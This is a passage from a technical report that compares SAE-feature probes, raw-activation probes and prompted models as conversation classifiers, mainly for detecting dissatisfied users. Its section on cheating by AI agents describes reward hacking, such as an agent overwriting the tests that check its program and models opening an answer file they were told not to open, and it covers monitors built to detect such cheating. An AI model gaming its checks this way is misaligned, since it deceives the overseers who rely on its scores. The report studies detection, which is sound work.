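The sum has the opposite weakness, because a feature that is slightly active on many tokens adds up to a large total in any long chat. Gallifant and colleagues summed each feature over all tokens, then set the total to 1 if it was above 1 and to 0 otherwise. This makes the input easy to read, since each feature is either present or absent, but in very long conversations a great many features would count as present.

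The maximum is sensitive to outliers, because one odd token can set the value for the whole conversation. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) makes this point in a study of texts about companies' environmental, social and governance records. Maximum pooling worked best on its social and governance tasks, but the last token worked best on the environmental one. Bricken and colleagues found that the maximum worked best on all their synthetic data, but the last token worked best on human-written prompts. They weren't sure why, but the maximum gave the classifier about 100 times more active features per prompt, which may have let it learn quirks of the synthetic text. A classifier trained on synthetic customer conversations could have the same problem.

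Maximum pooling suits SAE features better than raw activations, because individual dimensions of raw activations rarely represent a single concept. Kantamneni and colleagues found that maximum pooling worked poorly on raw activations.

Attention pooling learns which tokens to use. If x_t is the vector for token t, the classifier computes

score = Σ_t a_t (v·x_t), with a_t = e^(q·x_t) / Σ_s e^(q·x_s)

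Training sets two lists of weights, q and v. q determines how much each token counts, and v determines what the token contributes to the score. Learned pooling can make a large difference. On ToxicChat, a collection of prompts with toxicity labels, Meyoyan and Del Corro reached an F1 of 73.5% with a plain maximum or mean, 80.5% with a simple attention score and 84.5% with a more elaborate attention mechanism. The elaborate mechanism added 35 million trainable parameters, compared with about 3,000 for plain pooling. They used raw activations and pooled over layers the same way as over tokens, so the gain doesn't come from the choice of tokens alone.

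*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on Google's probes for its Gemini models, found that attention probes raised too many alarms on long contexts. One remedy is to use only the highest token score. Another is to average the scores over a sliding window of ten tokens and take the highest average, so that a single odd token matters less.

The classifier can also score every token first and then pool the scores. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) averages token scores, so readers can colour the text by score and see which parts of the text the evidence comes from. For a linear classifier, averaging the token scores gives the same result as averaging the features first, provided the averaging happens before the score is converted to the range from 0 to 1. The order matters when pooling takes the maximum instead, as the worked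 example will show.

A company with a few hundred labelled conversations could reasonably begin by taking each feature's maximum activation over the user turns. This method needs no training, keeps brief signals, and lets a reader look up the token that caused each high value.

### How to select features

A classifier trained on 16,384 SAE features and 500 conversations is likely to overfit, because some features will match the labels by chance. Feature selection reduces the number of features before or during training. A single feature is rarely enough, even if its name seems to fit the task. In the study by Smith and colleagues, no single feature could fit the training data, but about 20 together could, and they also worked on new examples of the same kind.

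Kantamneni and colleagues ranked features by the difference of class means. For feature i, this is

d_i = |mean strength in dissatisfied conversations − mean strength in the others|

They kept the 16 or 128 features with the largest differences, and using more features gave better results. Ranking by difference favours features that take large values. For example, if "rejects the last answer" averages 0.6 in dissatisfied conversations and 0.1 in the others, with a standard deviation of 0.3 within each group, its difference is 0.5. If "numbered list" averages 5.0 and 4.0, with a standard deviation of 4.0, it ranks higher with a difference of 1.0, although its values in the two groups overlap almost completely.

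The F-statistic corrects for this by dividing by the spread within each group. With n₁ dissatisfied conversations, n₀ others, group means m₁ and m₀, and a shared variance s² within the groups, it is

F = (m₁ − m₀)² / (s² × (1/n₁ + 1/n₀))

Only (m₁ − m₀)²/s² differs between the two features. It is 0.06 for the list feature and 2.8 for the rejection feature, so the ranking reverses.

Both measures score each feature separately, so they may pick ten features that all detect the same thing. The group lasso instead fits a linear classifier to all the features together, with a penalty that pushes all of a feature's weights to zero unless the feature improves the predictions enough. Each "group" consists of one feature's weights for the different classes. A yes-or-no monitor has only one weight per feature, so the method amounts to ordinary L1 regression.

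Gallifant and colleagues argue for keeping all the features. In their tests on toxic messages in five languages, using every feature, recorded only as present or absent, gave an F1 of 0.85–0.90 across different amounts of training data, compared with 0.75–0.80 for selected features. But when they trained on one language and tested on another, short lists of 10 to 50 features did better on average, and their results varied less. A short list seems the more cautious choice if the conversations are likely to change.

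A person can also check the classifier by reading the names of its features alongside their weights. Bricken and colleagues found a flaw in their synthetic training data this way. Their classifier gave a large negative weight to a feature for academic formatting instructions, such as a request for 2,000 words with headers in italics. Harmless prompts in the data happened to contain such instructions more often. When they added formatting requests to 300 harmful prompts, the classifier labeled almost all of them harmless, as did a classifier trained on raw activations from the same data.

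A feature's automatic label can also be misleading. One feature that Kantamneni and colleagues examined picked out places in Italy almost perfectly, but its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Anyone who deletes features because of their labels should first read some of the text that activates those features.

### The classifier and a worked score

Logistic regression with an L1 penalty is the usual choice for SAE features. Training minimises

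average prediction error + λ × Σ_i |w_i|

where the error is the usual logistic loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The absolute values push many weights to exactly zero, so the L1 penalty also selects features. For raw activations, Bricken and colleagues and Kantamneni and colleagues used an L2 penalty, which sums the squared weights and shrinks them without removing any.

A random forest trains many decision trees on random parts of the data and combines their votes. It can learn rules that a weighted sum can't express, for example that a repeated request matters only if the assistant had already answered. Goodfire tried logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost (which builds each tree to correct the errors of earlier ones) on SAE features, and the random forest worked best. Goodfire was labeling single tokens as personal data, so the result may not hold for whole conversations.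 Bricken and colleagues found that single decision trees did worse than logistic regression but were easy to read. Logistic regression is the better first attempt because it has few settings and its sums are easy to check.

Here is such a sum, with made-up weights. The classifier uses three features, each pooled by taking its maximum over the user's turns, and has a bias of −3.0.

| Feature | Weight | Strength in the parcel chat | Contribution | Strength in a satisfied chat | Contribution |
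|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| repeats the request | 0.6 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| rejects the last answer | 0.8 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| thanks | −1.0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | −3.0 |
| bias | | | −3.0 | | −3.0 |
| Total (the logit) | | | 1.4 | | −5.7 |

Logistic regression turns these totals into scores of about 0.80 and 0.003. Whether 0.80 is high enough to flag depends on the cut-off, which the company sets separately. Because the bias is negative, a chat with none of the three features scores only 0.05, so a high score requires positive evidence.

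The example also shows a weakness of pooling over the whole conversation. If the parcel customer had ended with "thanks anyway, I'll ring someone", the "thanks" feature might have reached 3.0. The logit would have fallen to −1.6 and the score to 0.17, even though she was just as dissatisfied. The company can avoid this by scoring each user turn separately and keeping the highest score. "I did that. The ORDER." would still score 0.80, and the polite ending would not lower the conversation's score. This also fits the labelling definition, under which one message is enough.

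Scoring by turn makes false flags more likely in long conversations. If the classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless turns and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag about a third of harmless conversations with 20 user turns. The company then has to require a higher score before flagging a turn or train the classifier directly on the highest turn scores.

### TopicScope, a complete example

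*Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (Mallagundla and Patel, 2026) tested many of these choices side by side. Its system, TopicScope, labels the topic of each token as a model writes, so it needs no pooling. A company could use it to notice when a billing assistant starts giving legal advice. The seven topics are enterprise documents, news and general content, customer service, legal, financial, human resources and healthcare.

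The data consist of 10,000 synthetic conversations, each with one prompt and one response. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna wrote them, marked where each topic began and ended, and checked the results. The conversations cover 2.65 topics on average. A quarter of those with several topics change subject without a phrase like "on a separate note", so that a classifier can't rely on these phrases. Mallagundla and Patel used 7,000 conversations for training, 1,500 for comparing settings and 1,500 for testing.

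They passed the text through Gemma 3 1B and Gemma 3 4B and applied freely available SAEs to the last ten layers. They kept 150 of the 16,384 features in each layer, giving the classifier 1,500 inputs per token. They compared four ways of choosing the 150. Summation keeps the features with the largest total strength and ignores the topic labels, which the F-statistic and the group lasso both use. Dynamic selection keeps the 150 strongest features for each token, so the list changes from token to token.

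They fed the features to three kinds of small network. A GRU updates a running summary at each token, a convolutional network processes the latest 379 tokens, and a small transformer can attend to any earlier token in the text. The table gives macro F1, in percent, on the test conversations for Gemma 3 4B.

| Input | GRU | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | 87.4 | 92.4 | 91.8 |
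| F-statistic | 96.4 | 95.5 | 95.0 |
| Group lasso | 96.3 | 95.5 | 94.9 |
| Dynamic selection | 92.4 | 97.1 | 94.0 |
| Raw activations | 96.3 | 97.5 | 94.9 |

On the smaller Gemma 3 1B, every combination scored between 94.0 and 97.3, including those that used summation. On the 4B model, summation cut the GRU's score to 87.4, and using the labels to choose the same number of features raised it to 96.4. Summation picks the strongest features, which aren't necessarily the ones that differ between topics. The GRU with summation also depended heavily on one layer. When Mallagundla and Patel set that layer's features to zero, the overlap between predicted and true topics fell by 32.5 points. With the F-statistic, doing the same to any layer lowered the overlap by at most 1.2 points. The F-statistic did as well as the group lasso and is simpler to compute, so it is a sensible default for a company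 that already has labels.

#### From text it reads to text it writes

Mallagundla and Patel trained the classifiers on text that Gemma had only read. They then had Gemma answer 1,000 test prompts and applied the same classifiers to its activations as it wrote. The classifiers should transfer, because a model computes a token's activation from the tokens up to that point in the same way whether it is reading or writing. With label-based or dynamic selection, the classifiers assigned 90–98% of tokens to a topic the prompt had asked for, compared with about 38% expected from random labels. The GRU with summation on the 4B model reached only 69%.

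Nobody labelled the generated responses, so these figures don't show whether each token got the right topic. A classifier could confuse two requested topics without lowering its score. The second measure was how often every requested topic received at least a tenth of the tokens. With summation, this happened in 95–99% of GPT-5.6 Luna's responses but only 34–69% of Gemma's. Mallagundla and Patel attribute most of the drop to Gemma, which they say skips topics when a prompt asks for several. That is plausible, but confirming it would require human labels.

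Given this result, a company that monitors stored chats can train a probe on finished transcripts and later run it live on the same model, if the company hosts that model.

#### Changes to the text

To see whether the classifiers relied on the order of passages or the text around them, Mallagundla and Patel edited test responses in four ways. They inserted jokes and small talk between topics, removed a topic, rearranged the passages, or swapped a passage for another on the same topic. With dynamic selection, no edit lowered macro F1 by more than 5 points. The transformer had the largest drop, on rearranged passages. Every training response had followed the order of the prompt, and the transformer had apparently learned to rely on that order. The convolutional network, whose short window mostly left out the prompt, never dropped by more than 1.1 points.

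TopicScope has no label for "none of these", so the classifiers had to assign the inserted jokes to one of the seven topics, and they labeled most of them as news. One GRU's precision on news fell from 84% to 61%. A dissatisfaction monitor has a "no evidence" label, but it could fail in a similar way if its training data had no examples of, say, a user angry at a courier.

#### Raw activations and the size of the classifier

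Raw activations did about as well as SAE features, as the last row of the table shows. Mallagundla and Patel list only one random seed for training, so a lead of a point or less means little. A fixed selection of SAE features did make the classifiers smaller, with 1.4 to 3.6 million parameters for either Gemma model. Classifiers using raw activations had 4.0 to 9.8 million on the 1B model and 7.6 to 20.7 million on the 4B model, since a larger model has longer activations. Dynamic selection produced the largest classifiers, at 14.9 to 42.5 million.

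The saving is modest, because even 20.7 million parameters are only about 0.5% of a 4-billion-parameter model that has to run anyway. A raw-activation classifier that read fewer than ten layers would also be smaller. A better reason to prefer the SAE version is that each of its 1,500 inputs is a feature that someone can look up.

All the training and test conversations came from the same generator, and TopicScope has not been tested on human-labelled data from a deployed assistant. Topics are also easier to detect than dissatisfaction, because a passage about invoices is full of words about invoices, while the parcel customer's message "The ORDER" is a complaint only because of the messages before it.

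## How accurate the classifiers are against models that read the text

TopicScope's classifiers were compared only with one another. A company choosing between a probe and model annotation needs to know how accurate the probe is compared with a model that reads the same text and answers a question about it. Researchers have made this comparison for personal data, harassment, risky requests and cheating by AI agents. In some cases the probe was much more accurate than the reading model, and in others it was clearly less accurate. Much of this variation seems to come from how capable the reading model was and whether it had any training for the task.

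### Personal data in Rakuten's messages

The classifiers beat models that read the text by the widest margin in a study that Goodfire published in October 2025 with Rakuten, a Japanese internet company. Goodfire sells interpretability tools and ran the comparison itself, so its choice of models to compare with the probe deserves scrutiny. Rakuten wanted to filter personal data out of messages to its AI agents. The filter had to check every message, in both English and Japanese, and missing somebody's address was worse than a false alarm.

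Goodfire trained its SAE probe on synthetic messages written by a language model because it could not train on real customers' personal data. The probe uses features from Llama 3.1 8B, which runs as a sidecar, to label each token as part of a name, address, phone number or email address, or as none of these. Goodfire tested the probe on synthetic messages and on real messages from Rakuten, which varied more in format and length.

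Goodfire reports an F1 of 96% for the SAE probe. When Goodfire prompted the same Llama model to find the personal data, the F1 was 51%. Goodfire concludes that activations can hold a lot of information that is hard to extract by prompting. But the probe had learned from labelled examples, while the prompted model had only a prompt, so the gap could come from the training rather than the activations.

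Another of Goodfire's baselines helps to separate these explanations. Goodfire fine-tuned DeBERTa, a language model much smaller than Llama 3.1 8B, by adjusting its weights on synthetic examples, then counted how many items of personal data each method found. DeBERTa and the SAE probe did equally well when a match required exactly the right first and last token, but DeBERTa did better when a match required at least half of the item's tokens. DeBERTa has no access to Llama's activations, so training on examples probably explains much of the jump from 51% to 96%.

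Goodfire accepts that fine-tuning is the better choice in some settings, but argues for probes because a company's needs grow. Training a fine-tuned model to detect something new can make it worse at what it already does, while adding a new probe leaves the existing ones unchanged.

Of the stronger models that Goodfire only prompted, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Opus 4.1 were about as accurate as the probe but cost much more. Both models date from 2025, and a newer one might do better, although the probe's 96% leaves little room for improvement. Personal data is also easy for both probes and models to detect, because items such as phone numbers look much the same wherever they appear. Similar accuracy on this task is therefore weak evidence that a probe would match these models on a property that people find hard to judge.

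The SAE probe also beat Goodfire's raw-activation probes, which surprised Goodfire because earlier work had mostly found no such advantage. Goodfire suggests three possible explanations besides the small size of its SAE. The shift from synthetic to real messages may have been larger than the shifts in earlier studies. Goodfire's probe labelled single tokens, whereas others had labelled whole prompts after maximum pooling. Much of the data was also in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B doesn't officially support. The SAE probe lost its lead on English-only data, which gives some support to the language explanation. A company that labels whole conversations with English-speaking customers would lack two of the conditions that may have favoured the SAE probe.

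Goodfire also deliberately mislabelled between 1% and 50% of the personal data in its training set. The SAE probe was generally more robust to these errors than the raw-activation probe, even in English. This could be useful for anyone with unreliable labels, but the experiment only tested random swaps between kinds of personal data, such as a name labelled as an address, and not the consistent errors that an annotator can make.

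### Asking a model, probing it, or doing both

Llama 3.1 8B is a weak annotator. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Henk Tillman and Dan Mossing of OpenAI used a stronger one, a version of GPT-4o, and took both the answers and the activations from it. The four tasks were detecting harassment, detecting violence, telling right from wrong answers to obscure factual questions, and sorting about 10,000 film reviews into positive and negative. The harassment and violence tasks used 2,610 passages that experts had labelled by hand, some of them chats with several turns.

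Asking the model required no training. Tillman and Mossing gave it the passage and a yes-or-no question, then scored the passage by how much more strongly the model favoured "Yes" than "No" as its next word. An AUROC can be computed from these scores, as it can for any probe.

Prompted probing uses the same kind of question but ignores the model's answer. Tillman and Mossing trained a logistic regression on the activation at the last token, just before the model replies. Because the question comes after the transcript, the model can process the transcript once and reuse that computation for every further question. Placing the question before the transcript as well helped only slightly.

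SAE probing did not use a question. The SAE had about 512,000 features, of which 64 were active on each token in training. Tillman and Mossing used maximum pooling and trained a logistic regression on the 1,000 features whose means differed most between classes. The choice of 1,000 mattered little. With plenty of training data, ten features were enough for competitive results on harassment.

Asking a model directly to classify the text was a strong baseline that was hard to beat with few labelled examples. With enough examples, prompted probes, SAE probes and raw-activation probes could all outperform it. Prompted probes needed the fewest examples, and SAE probes caught up with them as the training set grew. Tillman and Mossing's recommendation depends on the resources a company has.

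| Labelled examples | Compute to run a question on each conversation | Suggested method |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Ask the model |
| Plenty | Yes | Prompted probing |
| Plenty | No, but an SAE is available | SAE probe |
| Plenty | No, and no SAE | Raw-activation probe |

The compute column matters most to a company that reads activations from its own assistant as it answers, because adding a question means running the model again. A company with a sidecar already processes every conversation separately, so a question at the end adds only a sentence or two to the text. For that company, prompted probing is the natural alternative to an SAE probe, and on this evidence it needs fewer labels. When Tillman and Mossing trained probes in one language or format and tested them in another, prompted probes also did at least as well as ordinary last-token probes, while SAE probes were less reliable.

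Combining SAE probing with asking the model directly hardly improved on the better of the two alone, whether the question came before probing or the probe received the model's own "Yes" or "No". Putting up to 32 labelled examples in the prompt didn't improve the model's answers either, and tended to make them worse on harassment and violence.

The probes' clearest advantage was on the factual questions, where all of them did much better than asking the model whether its answer was right. The model had given those answers itself, and its activations apparently held signs of error that were missing from its "Yes" or "No". There is less reason to expect such hidden information when a sidecar classifies dissatisfaction, because the evidence is in what the customer wrote and the sidecar did not write the assistant's replies.

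SAE probes did poorly on film reviews when they had few examples. Tillman and Mossing found that most of the useful information was on the last token, so taking the maximum over all tokens mainly added noise. Reading the SAE only at the last token worked better. This fix doesn't transfer to customer chats, because they don't build up to one verdict as a film review does.

Tillman and Mossing say they probably underrate asking a model to classify the text. They spent little effort on the wording of the questions, and they didn't let the model reason before it answered, as a company normally would on a hard case. They also didn't fine-tune a model for comparison, but they mention that a much smaller fine-tuned moderation model matched or slightly beat their best methods. That model was trained on a different and larger data set, so the comparison is informal, but it agrees with DeBERTa's result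 at Rakuten. The test sets were also small. With 149 harassing passages and 373 others, an AUROC of 0.95 has a margin of error of about 0.025.

### High-stakes conversations

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports that asking a model to judge the text was more accurate than using probes. It counts a conversation as "high-stakes" if the text indicates that it could lead to significant harm, for example because someone wants medical advice. Detecting this is more like detecting dissatisfaction than finding a phone number, because the judgement depends on the situation as well as the words. The probes used raw activations. McKenzie and colleagues left out SAEs because earlier work had raised doubts about their reliability for monitoring.

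The probes were trained on conversations generated by GPT-4o, using activations from layer 31 of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model with 80 layers. They were then tested on six other datasets, most of them written by people, including chats, medical notes and attempts to provoke harmful replies. The probes were compared with Llama and Gemma models of various sizes, some only prompted and some fine-tuned on the same generated conversations.

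The probes reached an average AUROC above 0.91, beating the smallest models, the prompted models with 8 billion and 12 billion parameters, and a fine-tuned 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. The largest prompted models did better than the probes, including Llama 3.3 70B, whose activations the probes used. A fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B also did better. At Rakuten, by contrast, prompting a model had worked far worse than probing it. The results may differ partly because a 70-billion-parameter model follows instructions much better than an 8-billion-parameter one.

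The probes looked weaker at a strict threshold. When only 1% of the harmless conversations were flagged, the best probe found 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best text-reading model found 55%. If the same rates held for the 10,000 conversations with 500 dissatisfied users, either monitor would wrongly flag 95 satisfied users. The probe would find 215 of the dissatisfied users and the text-reading model 275, but their precisions would be similar, at 69% and 74%.

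The test probably favoured the probes more than real traffic would. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so a probe could score higher by learning how GPT-4o labels high stakes, while the prompted models had to rely on the wording of the prompt. McKenzie and colleagues checked some labels by hand and found substantial agreement. They also removed every conversation that GPT-4o rated in the middle of the scale or could not label confidently. A dissatisfaction test filtered in the same way would drop messages like "SHORTER" and keep the obvious complaints. The comparison included no frontier model, so the gap to the best available annotator could be larger than 12 points.

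Adding 32 labelled conversations from the test collections' own sources improved the probes considerably, and adding more made them more accurate than the prompted Llama 3.3 70B. Keeping the invented conversations in the training set still helped even with 256 of these examples. McKenzie and colleagues didn't give the fine-tuned models the same extra examples, which might have improved those models just as much.

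They also suggest why their probes needed real examples to beat prompting, while some of Tillman and Mossing's beat it without any special step. Tillman and Mossing trained on real data that resembled the test data, and put less work into their prompts. If that is right, a probe's lead over annotation reflects the effort put into each method as much as any advantage of using activations. A company that spends far more time on its probe than on its prompt will probably conclude that probes are better.

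One probe gave a high score to someone who had picked up a food delivery through an emergency exit, and the score fell when the word "emergency" was removed. It also missed a request about "responsible money laundering", apparently because of the ethical wording. Jokes lowered the scores of some dangerous prompts, and so did padding, such as a request for a Barcelona itinerary placed before a request for instructions on harassing people. A dissatisfaction probe could fail in the same ways, by flagging a user who wants help with an angry letter to her landlord or missing one sharp remark in a long, friendly chat.

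### Cheating by AI agents

Another well-studied target is reward hacking, in which an AI system gets a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. For example, an agent might overwrite the test that checks its program. The evidence is usually spread over a long record of actions, so reward hacking is a useful comparison for conversations whose problem isn't in any one message.

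In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) built a classifier that doesn't use a language model's activations. They trained a small text encoder to map records of agents' work to points on a sphere, so that records with similar rewards and other recorded signals were close together, and applied a linear classifier to those points. Its AUROC was 0.947, against 0.951 for a language model that judged the same records from the same information. At a false positive rate of 5%, the small classifier found 83% of the cheating and the language model found 71%. Two monitors with nearly the same AUROC can therefore differ by 12 points in the share of cheating they find at the threshold where a company would use them. The language model did better at McKenzie and colleagues' strict threshold, so it isn't predictable which kind of monitor will find more.

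String matching, an even simpler method, can be enough. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes a test on a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which learned to exploit a planted bug in the checker of an arithmetic exercise. Probes detected this almost perfectly, but so did matching strings in the output. The model had learned only crude tricks, and subtler ones might have been harder to catch with string matching. Still, a probe's accuracy is evidence for the value of activations only if a keyword search can't match it. To detect dissatisfaction, a list of phrases like "that's not what I asked" is the obvious first thing to try.

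Some researchers expect activations to help most when the output looks harmless. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) argue that reward hacking is difficult to detect from the final output alone. They built a monitor from SAE features and linear classifiers to detect it token by token as a model writes. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* makes a similar case for program code. It has an open model review code for security flaws and compares the model's answer with a linear probe on the same model's activations. The probe was trained on pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions and tested on real flaws of kinds absent from its training. As at Rakuten, though, the probe was trained on labelled examples, while the model was just given a prompt.

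Goodfire has also used a probe for cheating, but to change a model's behaviour. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that Goodfire gave models maths puzzles and a file of answers, which it told them not to open. Ordinary training taught the models to open the file almost every time. Goodfire therefore used the probe to penalise cheating during training, and says the method sharply reduces it. The models were about 1/300th the size of frontier systems. The result is only indirect evidence about monitoring, because a signal can be good enough to train on without being accurate enough to label individual cases.

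Model annotation needs testing as well. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, began using language models to look for reward hacking in its own evaluations before it had data on whether they did so reliably. It built *MALT* (2025), a collection of manually reviewed transcripts, to find out. A company that has used a frontier model to label conversations for months may also lack data on whether the labels are reliable.

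### Describing conversations instead of scoring them

A company may not know in advance what it wants to detect. For example, it might want to find out how this month's conversations differ from last month's, or what dissatisfied users have in common. SAE features suit this kind of search because the SAE records thousands of properties without anyone having to name them first.

Jiang and colleagues compared collections of text by counting how many texts in each contained a given SAE feature and listing the features with the largest difference. In the other method they tested, a language model compared matching texts from the two collections, proposed differences, and then summarised or grouped them. They applied both methods to replies from different AI models and had a language model check each proposed difference on every reply. The differences found with the SAE were larger on average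 than those found by the language model. The checks also confirmed them more often when one model's replies were compared with those of nine others, and about as often in simpler comparisons.

SAE features also tended to identify specific behaviours, such as asking a clarifying question, while the language model gave broader judgements, such as flawed reasoning. For example, SAE features showed that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguous questions more often than the other models. In the training data of an open model called Tulu 3, the SAE method linked maths prompts containing lists to replies that ended "I hope it is correct". The language model missed that link, and Tulu 3 turned out to have learned this pattern.

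Feature labels can describe a property indirectly. Jiang and colleagues had a model answer the same questions in various tones and checked whether the SAE's feature labels identified each tone. For a casual tone, the top feature's label correctly described slang and informal speech. For an organised tone, it described transitions between questions and answers in educational material. On a scale where 1 means the label matches the real property, 0.5 means it is related and 0 means it is unrelated, the top features averaged 0.8 for tone and 0.75 for film genres. A person can usually guess the real difference from several labels, but a dashboard that shows only the top one could confuse readers.

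In a search for texts with a given property, SAE features generally matched or beat text embeddings. When the query was for a model stuck in a repetitive loop, the embedding search returned a text about loops, while the SAE search returned one that repeated itself. The same distinction matters for detecting dissatisfaction, because a user can discuss customer complaints without being dissatisfied.

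Jiang and colleagues warn that SAEs label text imperfectly. One cause is feature absorption, in which a feature for a general concept stays inactive on some examples because a more specific feature activates instead. For example, a "complaint" feature might be zero on complaints about refunds. A trained probe can compensate by weighting both features, but counting complaints with a single feature will give too low a number.

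A language model can also write the features itself. It lists what is notable about each user turn or reply, and software groups similar entries into features. Such a feature can describe a whole turn, for example "the user doubts that the assistant understood", and the model can explain why it applies. But this method produces far fewer features than an SAE, and the model has to read and write about every conversation. An SAE feature has a strength on each token, so it is easy to find the exact words that activate it but harder to capture how a conversation developed.

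The company could combine these strengths by using the SAE to suggest specific differences between conversations that people labelled dissatisfied and the rest, then having a language model check them, as Jiang and colleagues did. Confirmed differences can then go into the written definition or the annotation prompt. In these experiments, the language model's annotations were used to decide which of the SAE's suggestions were true, so the results don't show that an SAE labels a single text more accurately than a language model does.

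### A few words or a whole exchange

Probes most easily detect properties that are visible in a few tokens, such as a phone number or, often, harassment. This fits with ten features being enough to detect harassment. High-stakes conversations are harder to detect. McKenzie and colleagues found that the label often depended on context from the whole conversation, and probes that used all tokens generally did better than those that used only the last token or the highest score.

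How hard a property is for an SAE probe to detect depends on whether the model represents it while reading, which isn't quite the same as how many tokens it spans. If the model already represents by "The ORDER" that the parcel customer is repeating herself, a feature may pick this up, but otherwise no pooling method can recover the information. Tillman and Mossing explain in their comparison of the methods that maximum pooling only collects what is already present in a nearly linear form at some token, whereas a question after the transcript prompts the model to work out the answer. A model that reasons in writing can also compare the second request with the first.

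Some expressions of dissatisfaction, such as "That's wrong", are clear from a single message, but others depend on context. "No, the order, not the profile" makes sense only with the previous reply. To recognise a repeated request, the model has to relate two messages that may be far apart. "Never mind, I'll ring someone" is a sign of failure in one chat and a change of plan in another. An SAE probe should therefore come closest to a frontier model on open complaints and fall behind on repeated requests and abandoned tasks. This prediction is based on other tasks and should be tested before anyone relies on it.

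GPT-5.1's drop in accuracy when Saito and colleagues showed it the assistant's reply already counts against the prediction.

The mix of cases can matter more than the choice of method. Suppose a probe finds 90% of open complaints and 40% of all other dissatisfied users. Its recall is 70% if 60% of dissatisfied users complain openly, but 50% if only 20% do. The same monitor could therefore perform quite differently for a bank whose customers spell out their grievances and a writing assistant whose users signal theirs by typing "again".

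Most of the favourable evidence also comes from short texts. Goodfire's probe processed at most 128 tokens at a time. The harassment and violence passages in Tillman and Mossing's tests were typically hundreds of tokens long, and all the texts that Jiang and colleagues analysed were shorter than 2,048 tokens. A support chat can fit within that limit, but a long session in which the user slowly loses patience may not, and these studies provide little evidence of how an SAE probe would handle it.

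### Evidence on dissatisfaction itself

None of these studies measured how accurately an SAE probe detects dissatisfied users. The nearest thing to direct evidence is a general claim by Gutenberg, a start-up that sells data analysis based on model features. Its *Interpretability as a new paradigm for data science* (2025) argues that measuring customer frustration with a probe is cheaper and more reliable than asking a model to rate customers' anger from 1 to 5, but it gives no accuracy figure for frustration.

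Gutenberg states that probes can match language models with up to a million times less compute. McKenzie and colleagues report a reduction of the same size for high-stakes conversations, but only where the activations are already available. Gutenberg also describes a project with a customer, Jimini Health, that looked for patterns in what users prefer, using data simulated for privacy reasons. Jimini's own team judged the findings significant for them, but that judgment is not a measure of whether a classifier labels frustrated users correctly.

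On the Samsung, ChatGPT and Copilot data, the small text classifiers trained on satisfaction labels beat a much larger model that had only a prompt. On Copilot, however, GPT-4 did better than the classifiers when it was also given a list of learned signs. These results are some indirect evidence that an SAE probe trained on such labels might beat a plain prompt too.

The classifiers' lead over GPT-4 may not hold against newer models, since GPT-4 is several generations old. Part of the lead may also be due to a vague prompt, because a trained classifier learns the conventions behind the labels from examples, while a prompted model has to guess them. The Copilot result suggests that a better description in the prompt closes the gap.

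A company could settle much of this by running a trial on data it already needs for testing. The trial would compare an SAE probe, a fine-tuned small text model, prompted probing and a current frontier model given the full written definition. Each would classify the same human-labelled conversations at the same false positive rate, and recall would be measured separately for open complaints, corrections, repeated requests and abandoned tasks. With 100 dissatisfied conversations, a measured recall of 70% would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Finding those 100 would take about 2,000 randomly chosen conversations if 5% of conversations are dissatisfied. Measuring recall as precisely for each of the four kinds of evidence would take several times more.

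## Whether sparse features do better than raw activations

Raw-activation probes and SAE probes both need one pass of the conversation through a language model, with no text generation. Most of the saving over model annotation therefore comes from using activations, with or without an SAE. Using an SAE limits the company to models and layers that have one, adds computation on every token and gives staff feature names to check. It is worth using only if the SAE probe classifies better or the named features help people find mistakes. The SAE probe was more accurate than the raw-activation probe at Rakuten, but TopicScope was about as accurate without its SAE.

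### What an SAE can add and what it loses

Leaving out a constant offset, an SAE splits each activation h into

h = Σ_i f_i d_i + e

where f_i is the strength of feature i, d_i is its direction, and e is whatever the SAE fails to rebuild. A raw-activation probe multiplies h by its weights w, which gives

w·h = Σ_i f_i (w·d_i) + w·e

The raw-activation probe therefore already gives every feature a weight, w·d_i. It can also use e, which is not in an SAE probe's input. If part of the evidence that a customer is annoyed is in e, only the raw-activation probe can use it.

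An SAE may do better because a raw-activation probe can't choose those weights freely. The probe has only the 4,096 numbers in w to set the weights of tens of thousands of features, whose directions overlap. Suppose the direction for "repeats the request" overlaps by 0.1 with the direction for order numbers. An order number with strength 20 then adds 2.0 along the "repeats the request" direction, as much as a real repetition with strength 2. An SAE can set that 2.0 to zero because its encoder removes weak values, while a raw-activation probe has to learn from labelled examples to ignore order numbers.

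An SAE probe may also need fewer examples. With 16 features, it has 17 parameters to fit, compared with 4,097 for the raw-activation probe, so it is less likely to match the training data by chance. The advantage is smaller than the difference in parameter counts, because choosing the 16 features from many thousands also depends on the labels. Only experiments can show whether this advantage makes up for the lost information.

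### Scarce, unbalanced and mislabelled data

Kantamneni and colleagues ran the broadest test, on 113 text datasets with yes-or-no labels. The tasks included telling front-page headlines from others, identifying happy tweets and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They used Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

They measured what a practitioner would gain from having SAE probes available. For each task, they trained five kinds of classifier on the last token's raw activation, from logistic regression to a small neural network. They chose the one with the highest AUROC on validation data and recorded its AUROC on separate test data. Then they added SAE probes to the candidates, chose again, and counted any rise in test AUROC as the value of the SAE.

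With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, an SAE probe was selected on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. This didn't surprise the researchers, since a raw-activation probe leaves little room for improvement when data are plentiful. They expected the SAE to help in harder conditions, so they cut the training set to as few as two examples and, in other runs, made one class as rare as 5%. SAE probes were selected on up to 40 tasks, but the average test score didn't meaningfully improve in any setting.

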